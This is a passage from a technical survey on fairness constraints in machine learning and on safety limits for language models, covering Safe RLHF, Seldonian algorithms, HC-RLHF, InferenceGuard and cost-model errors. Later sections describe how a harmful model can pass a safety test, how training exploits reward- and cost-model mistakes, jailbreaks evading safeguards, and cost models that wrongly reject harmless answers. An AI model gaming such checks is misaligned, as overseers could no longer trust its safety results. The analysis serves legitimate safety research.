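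Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. The gap between groups closed partly because the worse-off group got better results and partly because the other group got worse ones. The lending example, where the worse-off group gains nothing, is therefore an extreme case. But developers usually report only the gap, so readers can't tell how each group's results changed.

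The objection is strongest in medicine. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a screening system that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white ones. Its developers first raise detection among Black patients as far as they reasonably can. They can then close the remaining gap only by missing more cancers in white patients, which doesn't help Black patients. Equality of this sort has an ugly legal precedent. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court let that stand.

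Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down in some situations because it can remove an unjustified advantage, as when a college cannot afford to fund every sport as well as it has funded the most prestigious men's teams. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates the losses that limited resources force on a group from those that a fairness method adds. If the lender has money for exactly 100 loans, equal rates mean 50 loans for each group, so ten people in Group A lose loans and ten in Group B get them. Levelling Group A down to Group B's 40 loans would leave 20 loans unmade.

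A more modest defence is that a gap between groups is a useful warning. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) describes using group criteria to check for structural injustice, not to decide whether a theory of justice is satisfied. Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept equality measures for diagnosis, but object to using them to choose a model.

They propose minimum rates instead, such as a detection rate that the system must reach in every group. *OxonFair* (2024) presents a toolkit that can enforce such minimums, for example by maximising accuracy while requiring the system to find at least 70% of the positive cases in each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline for each group, which rules out levelling down the better-off group. The table shows how several such choices would affect the lender.

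| Rule | Group A approved | Group B approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff of 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 79% |
| Equal rates at the lowest cost | 40% | 40% | 77% |
| At least 50% in each group | 60% | 50% | 76% |
| Equal rates with exactly 100 loans | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Equal rates with no losses in Group A | 60% | 60% | 73% |

Levelling up can also harm borrowers in Group B. Each additional borrower has only a 20% chance of repaying, and defaulting on a loan can ruin a person's credit. Of the 60 people in Group B with that score, 12 would repay. To find them, the lender needs better information about the applicants, which post-processing can't supply.

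### Asking an LLM for both probabilities

If the best fair rule needs only a few probabilities, an LLM might be able to provide them. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) builds a method on this idea. The method works with models whose weights aren't public, such as GPT-4o, and its prompts don't ask the model to be fair.

Take the task of predicting who earns more than 50,000 dollars, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The developer removes sex from the record and asks the LLM three multiple-choice questions about each person. One is whether the person earns more than 50,000 dollars. The other two ask for the person's sex, once on the supposition that the income is above that amount and once on the supposition that it is not. The developer reads the probabilities of the answer letters and combines them:

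$$P(G, Y \mid x) = P(Y \mid x)\; P(G \mid Y, x)$$

This gives four probabilities per person, one for each combination of sex and income. Other tests of LLMs have shown that such probabilities are often badly calibrated, so the developer corrects them with a logistic regression fitted on data from people whose sex and income are on record. A fair algorithm then trains a small classifier on the corrected probabilities, while the LLM stays frozen. A new applicant's record goes through the same three questions and correction before the small classifier makes the decision.

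The number of questions depends on the task. For biographies, where pronouns usually reveal a person's sex, Xian and colleagues assumed that sex and occupation were independent once the text was known, so two questions were enough. OpenAI's interface to its closed models returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, but the biography task had 28 occupations, so the researchers treated any missing occupation as extremely unlikely.

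### A good method for small datasets

Xian and colleagues tried the method on five datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o. Two datasets were about income (Adult and newer census data), one was the COMPAS data on reoffending, and one contained the biographies. The fifth contained online comments to be labeled toxic or not, grouped by the religions they mentioned.

They also tried three fair algorithms. LinearPost is Xian and Zhao's post-processing method. MinDiff trains a small neural network and penalises differences between the groups' scores. The reductions method retrains a classifier repeatedly with changing penalties.

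Each combination received a single score summarising its accuracy at different levels of unfairness. The score is 0 for a method no better than giving everyone the most common label and 1 for perfect accuracy with perfect fairness. The fair algorithms generally did better than mixing an uncorrected classifier with one that gives everyone the same answer. More capable LLMs also tended to give better results.

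For the open models, the researchers also trained the same fair algorithms on the LLM's embeddings, the thousands of numbers that represent a text inside the model. For the Adult income and COMPAS data, they also trained them on the original columns, without the LLM. The probabilities gave better results than the embeddings and, in some cases, the original columns, but the training sets were deliberately small, with only 2,000 people for Adult and COMPAS.

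To see how much this mattered, they varied the number of training examples on Adult from 100 to 20,000, using the two Llama models. Below about 1,000 examples, the LLM's probabilities worked best. They give the classifier only four inputs, which leaves it little room to learn accidental patterns, while the processed table has 97 columns and the smaller Llama's embedding has 4,096 numbers. More examples teach the classifier to use its four inputs better but can't restore the information they leave out, so the results from the probabilities levelled off. The original columns then overtook them, and the embeddings did best with the most data.

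A hospital with 300 labelled patients is in the range where the method does best. It would still have to divide those patients among correcting the probabilities, training the classifier and testing the result.

### When the model cannot tell the groups apart

The LLM also has to estimate people's group membership. Leaving out the questions about the group made the results worse in nearly all cases, except on COMPAS, the biographies and the comments. In the biographies, a person's sex could be predicted with 88% accuracy from the 28 occupation probabilities alone. On COMPAS, the questions added almost nothing because the LLM was bad at estimating race. Even a classifier fitted to its answers reached only 66% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

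Suppose a model in the lending example gives each of the 200 applicants a 50% chance of being in Group A. This estimate is correct on average, since half of them are, but it doesn't distinguish between the groups. Every approval then counts half towards each group, so the calculation shows no gap, and the post-processing leaves the approval rates at 60% and 40%. The error is visible among the 60 applicants with a 0.9 chance of repaying, where the model's estimate is still 50% but 40 applicants, or 67%, belong to Group A.

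Xian and Zhao prove that it is enough for the group estimates to be right on average among people with the same scores, a form of multicalibration, even if they get individual people's groups wrong. In their own tests, calibrating the estimates often made the final classifier fairer, more accurate or both, though not on every dataset.

However, calibration can't add information that is missing from an applicant's file. Suppose the lender sees only each applicant's chance of repaying. Correct estimates would then give applicants at the three levels a 67%, 50% and 40% chance of being in Group A. To equalise the approval rates exactly, the lender would have to approve the best and the worst applicants at the same rate. The most accurate way to do that is to approve only the middle level, which gives an accuracy of 55%. No lender would want this rule, even though it satisfies demographic parity.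 Parity lowers accuracy by much more here, where the group is hidden from the rule, than the two points it loses when the lender knows the group.

### Putting the rule into training

The reductions method comes from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018). It is named for the way it reduces fair classification to a series of ordinary training runs that penalize some mistakes more than others. A different team conducted the mortgage audit.

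The first run produces an ordinary classifier. If that classifier approves too many people in Group A, the next run adds a penalty for each approval in Group A and subtracts one for each approval in Group B. These adjustments grow while the gap persists and shrink if it reverses. With a penalty of 0.4, the expected loss from approving a Group A applicant who has chance $p$ of repaying is $(1-p) + 0.4$, and the expected loss from rejecting them is $p$. Approval has the lower expected loss only when $p$ is above 0.7, the same cutoff as before. Each final decision is made by a classifier drawn at random from all the runs.

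In mathematical terms, the method looks for a balance in a game between two players:

$$\min_{Q}\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \Big[\,\mathrm{err}(Q) + \sum_k \lambda_k\,\big(\mathrm{gap}_k(Q) - c_k\big)\Big]$$

One player chooses the lottery $Q$ to keep the total low. The other sets the charges $\lambda_k$, which raise the total whenever a gap exceeds its permitted size $c_k$. Agarwal and colleagues cap the charges and prove that the procedure gets as close to the balance as the user wants in a limited number of rounds.

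They tested it on datasets about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations, where it generally matched or beat three older methods. Most of the methods removed much of the disparity without a large loss of accuracy, though the loss was greatest on the occupation data, which came from a Dutch census. Retraining a large LLM dozens of times would be very expensive, but their method works with any classifier, so Xian and colleagues could run it on a logistic regression that takes the LLM's probabilities as input.

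A newer approach tries to avoid retraining altogether. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, August 2026) works with neural networks that learn from a huge number of tables and can then fill in a missing column in a new one. The user supplies some complete rows as examples, and the model predicts the missing values in the others without further training. Like LLMs, these table models learn from examples in the input, but they read columns of numbers and categories, so they can't replace an LLM that reads discharge summaries.

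Kenfack and colleagues trained their model, FairTFM, on 300,000 artificial tables. In each table, they picked a random column to serve as the sensitive attribute. One part of the network predicted the label, and another predicted the sensitive attribute from the network's internal representation of a row. Training adjusted the rest of the network to make the sensitive attribute harder to predict. A setting controls how much weight this goal gets relative to accuracy. For example, a bank using FairTFM marks gender as sensitive in the example rows and doesn't have to supply it for new clients.

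On 120 census tasks, FairTFM with a weight of 0.7 had an average accuracy of 72.9% and a gap in selection rates of 7.7 percentage points. XGBoost without any fairness constraint had 74.4% and 11.6 points. On 12 tasks from other sources, the comparison also included XGBoost trained with the reductions method, using 11 settings for each fairness criterion. The table shows the version with the smallest gap in selection rates.

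| | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 78.0% | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| XGBoost with reductions | 77.7% | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| FairTFM, weight 0.7 | 75.2% | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| FairTFM, weight 10 | 73.4% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| FairTFM, weight 25 | 70.8% | 1.1 | 1.5 |

FairTFM reached smaller gaps in selection rates than the constrained XGBoost, but it lost more accuracy. The reductions method lost 0.3 points of accuracy, compared with 2.8 for the mildest FairTFM version in the table. Another reductions setting had a gap in true positive rates of 5.4 points, smaller than that FairTFM version's, at an accuracy of 77.8%. In a separate test on incomes in Alabama, FairTFM matched or beat constrained conventional models on equalized odds by gender, but did worse by age.

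The reductions results also look odd. When the researchers raised the permitted gap from 1 percentage point to 90, the actual gap in selection rates fell only from 6.8 to 6.6 points. A permitted gap of 90 points should leave XGBoost practically unconstrained, with an actual gap near 10 points. The setting probably didn't control the gap as intended, and a better-tuned version might have closed more of it.

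Kenfack and colleagues measured how much FairTFM's internal representation reveals about the sensitive attribute, but they prove no theorem about its fairness. A separate classifier told the groups apart with an AUC of 0.78 using the original data and 0.54 using the representation from the most heavily penalised version of FairTFM, where 0.5 is chance. The training evidently removed most of the information about the attribute, but a bank would still need to test the decisions on its own clients.

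### How much the theorems promise

For a yes-or-no decision with $K$ groups, Xian and Zhao's bound says that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{gap} \le \alpha + O\!\left(\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{K + \ln (K/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the gap the user permits, $N$ is the number of people whose records set the weights, and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest group's share of the population. A group that makes up 5% of the population instead of 50% makes the error term ten times larger, so it takes 100 times as many records to compensate. The bound in the reductions method depends on the number of training examples from each group, $n_a$. For common types of classifier, the error in group $a$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_a}$, so halving it takes four times as many people from that group.

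The $O$ notation omits constants that neither paper gives, so a bank can't use these formulas to calculate a number for its regulator. The formulas do show that the method works with enough data and which groups will cause problems. Xian and Zhao's bound also assumes that the group probabilities are correct. Checking those probabilities requires outcomes and group labels, even though setting the weights doesn't.

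The theorem also assumes that the records used to set the weights are separate from the data used to produce the probabilities. Xian and colleagues used the same examples to correct the LLM's probabilities and to train the fair classifier, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their results on new cases, although those results are still good measurements. A user with enough data can easily keep the two sets separate.

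To measure the actual gap in approval rates, the bank has to test the finished system on new cases. With 300 people in each group and approval rates near 50%, the measured gap is uncertain by about ±8 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing that to ±2 points takes about 4,800 people per group. Equalized odds requires more test data because it compares only people with the same outcome. If 16% of patients die within 90 days, a hospital with 300 test patients has only about 48 deaths to compare across all groups.

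The guarantee also holds for only one population. Suppose that next year, 20 of the 60 low-scoring applicants in Group B have a 0.4 chance of repaying instead of 0.2. They clear that group's cutoff of 0.3, so its approval rate rises to 60%, while Group A's stays at 40%. The same rule now produces a gap as large as the original one, but in Group B's favor. Xian and Zhao warn of a similar problem when a company later moves the thresholds to approve more or fewer people. The company then has to compute the weights again.

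### The law and separate cutoffs

The fair rule with the smallest loss refuses a Group A applicant who has a 0.6 chance of repaying and approves a Group B applicant with the same chance. If the groups are men and women, or two races, this is hard to reconcile with laws against treating people differently by sex or race. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts would have to decide whether an LLM's score for a résumé counts as such a test, but an employer who used separate cutoffs would be taking a serious risk.

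Ignoring the gap can also be risky. Agarwal and colleagues quote a US guideline for employers, the four-fifths rule, which says that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. In the lender's example, a single cutoff of 0.5 gives rates of 40% and 60%, a ratio of 67%, so an employer with those rates would not meet the guideline. Rejecting 10 of the middling candidates in Group A would raise the ratio to exactly 80% and lower accuracy by one point. But the employer could hardly pick those ten by their group without violating the 1991 law.

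Methods that don't require a person's group when making a decision may be easier to defend. The reductions method needs group labels only for training, and the final classifier can run without them. The method of Xian and colleagues is harder to defend because it removes race from the file and then uses an LLM to predict it. A rule that sets a higher threshold for people who are probably in Group A still treats them differently because of their group, and does so less accurately since the prediction can be wrong.

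Even testing for fairness requires data that an organisation may not have. US credit rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex. Mortgage lenders, however, must collect this information so that the authorities can look for discrimination. In the European Union, data protection law restricts data on ethnic origin much more tightly than data on sex or age. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made a narrow exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. A lender without group labels can guess them from names and addresses, but the reliability of its fairness test then depends on how accurate those guesses are.

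## Can a safety limit be built into training or generation?

A hospital that uses an LLM to score patients' risk may also want it to write their take-home advice. The hospital can check a risk score against what later happened, but it has no record of whether the advice was harmful. Developers therefore train a cost model to score how harmful a response is, in place of human judgement. They can limit this score while training the LLM, test it before release, or track it while the LLM is writing. Similar methods can limit unfairness in predictions, without a cost model, because developers can measure unfairness directly from recorded outcomes.

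### A limit on the average

Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses, $y$ and $y'$, to the same prompt $x$. A reward model then learns scores $r$ that predict which one they will prefer:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

If one response scores a point higher than another, the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. The LLM then writes many responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the LLM close to its earlier version, because training for a high score alone eventually teaches it to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

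A single score combines helpfulness and harm, which can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The workers also labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model $C$, which is meant to give harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

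Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\text{maximise } E[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

The developer chooses $d$, which sets how far below zero the average cost must be. Training subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward, raising $\lambda$ while the average cost is too high and lowering it once the average is low enough. The reductions method handles gaps between groups in much the same way.

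Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small open model, through three rounds of this training. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the responses also became more helpful. Seven fixed values of the penalty gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harm than the adjustable penalty did.

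This is a large improvement, but it was measured on one set of prompts. Even if the limit held exactly, it would permit some very harmful responses. If 95% of responses have a cost of −1 and 5% have a cost of 10, the average is −0.45, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one response in twenty is seriously harmful.

### Training that may return nothing

A penalty during training does not ensure that the finished model meets the limit. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed algorithms that test their own result and may refuse to return it. They called these algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a quantity $g$ that is positive when behaviour is unacceptable, and sets a permitted chance of error $\delta$. An algorithm $a$ with training data $D$ must then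 satisfy

$$P\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The probability is over the data that happened to be collected, like the 95% in the hospital's claim.

The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to choose a candidate model that performs well and looks likely to pass the test. It uses the other part, which had no influence on that choice, to calculate an upper confidence bound on $g$. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the user can keep the old system or collect more data.

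The limit can apply to fairness as well as safety. Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Three standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability. In a second task, the researchers predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0 and enforced five fairness definitions one at a time, including demographic parity and equalized odds. Their algorithms reliably kept to the limits, but Fairlearn, which implements the reductions method, and another fairness tool each broke the limit for at least one definition.

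Their safety example was a program that calculates insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed changes that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. Over 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never did so, because it left the treatment unchanged until the evidence was strong enough. It could improve the treatment with one to five months of data.

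The guarantee is slightly weaker than it sounds because it counts "no solution found" as safe. If a training method only produces models just over the limit, the test rejects at least 95% of them when $\delta$ is 5%, but every model that passes is unsafe. Repeating the process adds to the risk, as trying many prompts does. Over 20 runs, even with fresh data each time, the chance of passing at least one unsafe model could be as high as 64%.

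Splitting the data also weakens the guarantee when data is scarce. If the hospital used 150 of its 300 labelled patients to choose a system and found no dangerous mistakes among the other 150, it could put the mistake rate below 2%, rather than the 1% it could claim by testing on all 300. The test can only reject a bad model, not repair it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a solution that a third party has already trained. A hospital that rents an LLM can still run the test, but if the model fails, the hospital has to change something other than the model, such as the prompt or the threshold.

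### Testing a language model before release

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) combines this design with Safe RLHF. Its method, HC-RLHF, also starts with a reward model and a cost model, then splits the prompts into a training set and a smaller set for the safety test.

During training, the limit is deliberately pessimistic. The LLM has to satisfy

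$$\text{mean cost} + K \times \text{standard deviation of cost} \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the highest acceptable average cost. The extra term is there because training checks the cost again and again on the same prompts, which makes a candidate look safer than it is. $K$ depends on the confidence level, the number of responses in each training step and the size of the test set. At 90% confidence, with 32 responses per step and 4,000 for the test, it would be about 0.97. The average cost in training would then have to be almost a full standard deviation below the limit, though the test itself would require a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations.

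After training, the LLM answers the $m$ held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. Their mean $\bar{c}$ and standard deviation $s$ give an upper bound on the true average cost:

$$U = \bar{c} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The factor $t$ comes from Student's t distribution and is about 1.65 for 95% confidence. HC-RLHF returns the model only if $U$ is at or below $\tau$.

Suppose the limit is zero, the mean cost is −0.10 and the standard deviation is 1.2. With 1,000 test responses, the margin is $1.65 \times 1.2/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.06$. The bound is then about −0.04, and the model passes. With 200 responses, the margin is 0.14 and the bound is about +0.04. The same model fails because 200 responses are too few to show that it meets the limit.

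Chittepu and colleagues prove that HC-RLHF has at most a $\delta$ probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds $\tau$. A model that breaks the limit can pass only if $U$ falls below its true average cost, and a valid 95% bound does that at most 5% of the time. The proof doesn't depend on the LLM's size or on how well training went. Like the earlier bounds, it requires independent test prompts from the population in use, but it also assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can weaken if users start asking different things or rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

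They tested HC-RLHF on Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, where the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. For the two larger models, GPT-4o mini compared responses from HC-RLHF with those from Safe RLHF on 100 prompts. The table leaves out ties.

| | HC-RLHF better | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, helpfulness | 55 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmlessness | 46 | 29 |
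| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49 | 33 |

The lead in helpfulness is clear. Both models also show a lead in harmlessness, but in each case it is small enough that chance could explain it.

To check the guarantee, the researchers ran the whole procedure 30 times on the smallest model, with a permitted failure rate of 10%. None of the 30 models broke the limit. By the Clopper–Pearson calculation, this puts the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the permitted 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting a bad model. In another experiment, the researchers tightened the limit in steps from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but the researchers trained each model only once per limit.

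### How a dangerous model can pass

The t-test is exact only when the sample mean is normally distributed. With many samples the mean is usually close to normal, but the approximation can fail badly when harm is rare and severe. Suppose that one in 1,000 responses from the model with a mean cost of −0.10 had a cost of 200 instead. The true average would then be about +0.10, which is over the limit. A test on 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of including none of these harmful ones, and in most of those cases the model passes. The test should pass such a model at most 5% of the time, but it would pass it about 31% of the time.

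The hospital's count of dangerous mistakes is a simpler example of the problem. If none of the 300 patients had one, the standard deviation is zero and the t-test gives an upper bound of 0%, when the correct bound is 1%. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on approximations like this one, a definition that covers HC-RLHF with a t-test.

Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as a replacement. It needs no normal distribution, only a lowest possible cost $a$ and a highest possible cost $b$:

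$$U = \bar{c} + (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

If costs can range from −5 to 5, a model with a mean cost of −0.10 needs about 15,000 test responses to pass at 95% confidence, compared with about 400 for the t-test. Since a computer does the scoring, 15,000 responses may well be feasible, and a developer who wants to claim a guarantee should probably use that many.

Even a better bound on average harm allows rare, terrible responses. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tries to limit the whole distribution of harm scores, which it calls costs. Its method, RAD, aims for stochastic dominance, which means that for any level of harm, the new model is no more likely to exceed it than a reference model is. This would rule out a model that lowers the average but produces severe responses more often than the reference model.

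However, the constraint that RAD uses in training is weaker than dominance. It sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest, compares them rank by rank, and requires the new model's improvements to add up to a large enough total, ignoring the ranks where the new model is worse. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, and the new model has the mix from before, with 95% at −1 and 5% at 10. The total improvement is 0.95, so the new model meets any requirement up to that number. The paper acknowledges that the measure does not by itself certify dominance. Developers can give the worst responses more weight in the total. In the experiments, RAD produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF, including on a separate set of harmful requests, and stayed about as helpful.

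### Keeping to a budget while writing

Another option is to leave the LLM's weights alone and control what it writes. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, present a method called InferenceGuard that gives each response a safety budget. The budget starts at $z_0 = d$ and falls as the text incurs costs:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

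Here $c_t$ is the safety cost of the token at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight. With $\gamma = 1$ and a budget of 10, two tokens with costs of 2 and 5 leave 3. A third token with a cost of 3 or more would use up the rest.

The theorem is about an idealised system that receives an infinite penalty whenever the budget runs out. Any way of writing that had a chance of using up the budget would have an infinite expected penalty. So if the best way of writing has a finite expected penalty, it is "almost surely safe", meaning that the total cost stays within the budget with probability one. Since an LLM writes a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, the idealised system would in fact never exceed the budget.

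The result holds only if at least one way of answering the prompt stays within the budget and the system finds the best one. Costs also can't be negative, because a response could then exceed the budget partway through and get back under it by adding harmless sentences. Safe RLHF's cost model gives safe responses negative scores, so a developer would have to adjust them. "Safe" means only that the total score is within the budget, so a harmful response can count as safe if the cost model scores it too low.

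The practical version of InferenceGuard doesn't meet all of these conditions. It replaces the infinite penalty with a large number and searches only a few continuations at a time. A small network, the critic, uses the LLM's internal state to predict whether each continuation will end within the budget and how helpful it will be. The search keeps the most promising continuations and extends them. If it finds no safe continuation, it tries again, excluding at each position the tokens it used there in failed attempts.

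With Alpaca-7B, 91.04% of responses stayed within the budget and the rest exceeded it, so the theorem doesn't describe this system. With Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, all responses stayed within it. InferenceGuard did better than several other methods of steering a fixed model, but the evaluation used the same cost model that defined the budget. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, to future work.

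A much simpler way to guarantee that no response exceeds the budget is to have a program score each finished response and replace any that is over budget with a fixed refusal. This works whatever the LLM writes, provided that the refusal is itself within the budget. InferenceGuard's contribution is therefore to find helpful answers within the budget, so that the system refuses less often. It offers little when a prediction is read from a single answer letter, because there is no intermediate text to steer.

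*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes LARA, another method for models with fixed weights. It scores responses by $r - \lambda c$, the reward minus a multiple of the cost. If $\lambda$ is 1, a response with reward 4 and cost −1 scores 5 and beats one with reward 5 and cost 2, which scores 3. LARA tunes $\lambda$ on a small set of prompts. In the paper's theory, a higher $\lambda$ never raises the expected cost, so a simple search can find the value that just meets the limit.

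The limit again applies to the average cost. LARA's theory covers choosing among complete responses, as when the LLM writes several answers and a program picks the one with the highest score. If the same formula is used to choose each token, LARA is only a heuristic, according to the paper. LARA worked best with complete responses, where it performed almost as well as methods that retrain the model.

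### When the cost model is wrong

All these limits apply to a cost model's scores, while users care about actual harm. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) distinguishes the learned "proxy" reward from the "gold" reward that reflects what people want, and the same distinction applies to costs. HC-RLHF's guarantee covers the proxy cost. If the cost model scores a certain kind of harmful advice as harmless, an LLM that often gives that advice can pass the safety test, however many samples the test uses.

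Dai and colleagues found that a cost model trained on data from all three rounds agreed with the safety labels for 85.83% of test responses and ranked pairs by harm correctly 70.44% of the time. If a cost model were wrong about 14% of harmful responses and 14% of safe ones, and an LLM wrote 50 of each, a filter that passes only responses with a negative cost would let through 43 safe responses and 7 harmful ones. Some of the error comes from the crowdworkers who supplied the labels, since they agreed with one another about safety only 66.53% of the time.

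Training can make the cost model's errors matter more, because it favours responses whose harm the model underestimates. Choosing the best of many responses can have the same effect, since a longer list is more likely to contain a harmful response with a good score. In the Safe RLHF experiment, however, human labels showed that harmful responses fell to 2.45%, so training had reduced harm as people judged it and not only the scores.

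Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the fault lies in training cost models on comparisons. When two harmless responses are compared, one must still rank as more harmful, which may push its score above zero, where it counts as unsafe. In their supporting calculation, five responses make ten pairs but have only five safety labels, so the rankings outnumber the labels two to one. If one safe response scores −0.9 and another safe response always ranks as more harmful, the second scores about +0.1.

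The calculation doesn't fit Safe RLHF very well. The loss published by Dai and colleagues includes both responses' labels with every comparison, so the rankings don't outnumber the labels as they do in the calculation. With one label for each ranking, the same calculation gives the second response a score of −0.45, well below zero.

The objection is more serious for HC-RLHF, whose cost model learned from rankings alone. A ranking depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave the training loss unchanged but raise a mean cost of −0.10 to 4.90. A limit of zero therefore need not match what people would call safe, and a developer would need labelled responses to decide where to set the limit.

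Pandit and colleagues also tested Safe RLHF's cost model, with more damaging results. Its ratings appeared to depend more on alarming words than on meaning. For example, it rated as unsafe a response telling a novelist that a character couldn't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. On XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, its judgements of two models' responses scored 0.07 and 0.32. Human judgements of the same responses scored 0.89 and 0.92.

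Their remedy is a cost model trained on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe, with no comparisons between responses. It scored 0.91 and 0.96 on XSTest. They also ran both cost models on 1,000 responses from a model trained with Safe RLHF, and human experts checked the results.

| | Rated safe | Confirmed by experts | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's cost model | 94 | 86 | 91% |
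| New cost model | 786 | 714 | 91% |

The new model wrongly rejects far fewer good responses than the old one. But the responses it rates safe are no more likely to be safe, and experts judged about 9% of them harmful. Even a perfect guarantee about this cost model's ratings would not correct that error.

The second part of the remedy replaces the adjustable penalty with a fixed one, which applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. Pandit and colleagues prove that if the penalty $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, then the best possible model exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. (Their proof assumes that the average reward isn't negative. If rewards can go down to $-R_{\max}$, the penalty has to be twice as large.)

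This theorem doesn't certify a trained LLM, despite the word "certifiable". It covers the average cost of an exact optimum, which nobody can expect training to find. The method also has no test on held-out data like the one in HC-RLHF. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate penalty instead of calculating one from the theorem. When they tried a penalty of 30, all the responses counted as safe, but many became much less helpful.

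The measured results are better than Safe RLHF's. On 1,172 prompts, human judges found the new model's response less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's less harmful 455 times. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, the new model gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22, though this test used the new cost model to judge safety. The experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from the better cost model and how much from the fixed penalty.

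If people label a random sample of the finished LLM's responses, as they could for the agents that check answers, the cost model's errors can't weaken the final guarantee. If 10 of 1,000 sampled responses were harmful, the true rate of harmful responses would be below about 1.7%, with 95% confidence.

### Small models, large judges

Most of the models in these experiments are small by current standards. HC-RLHF used models with up to 3 billion parameters, and Safe RLHF and InferenceGuard used models with 7 billion. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended Safe RLHF to models that also read images, with about 7 billion parameters. Newer work does not always use larger models, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) applies a limit on expected cost to a model with only 70 million parameters.

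A safety test only needs a sample of responses, so its statistics work the same way for an LLM of any size. But a cost model may be less able to recognise harm in a larger LLM's responses. In the August experiment, a cost model with 7 billion parameters evaluated an LLM a hundred times smaller. A developer of a leading model would have to rely on a cost model that may be no more capable than the LLM it evaluates, and both cost models and crowdworkers could have difficulty recognising bad advice from a very capable LLM.

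## Can a model's error rate be capped by letting it abstain?

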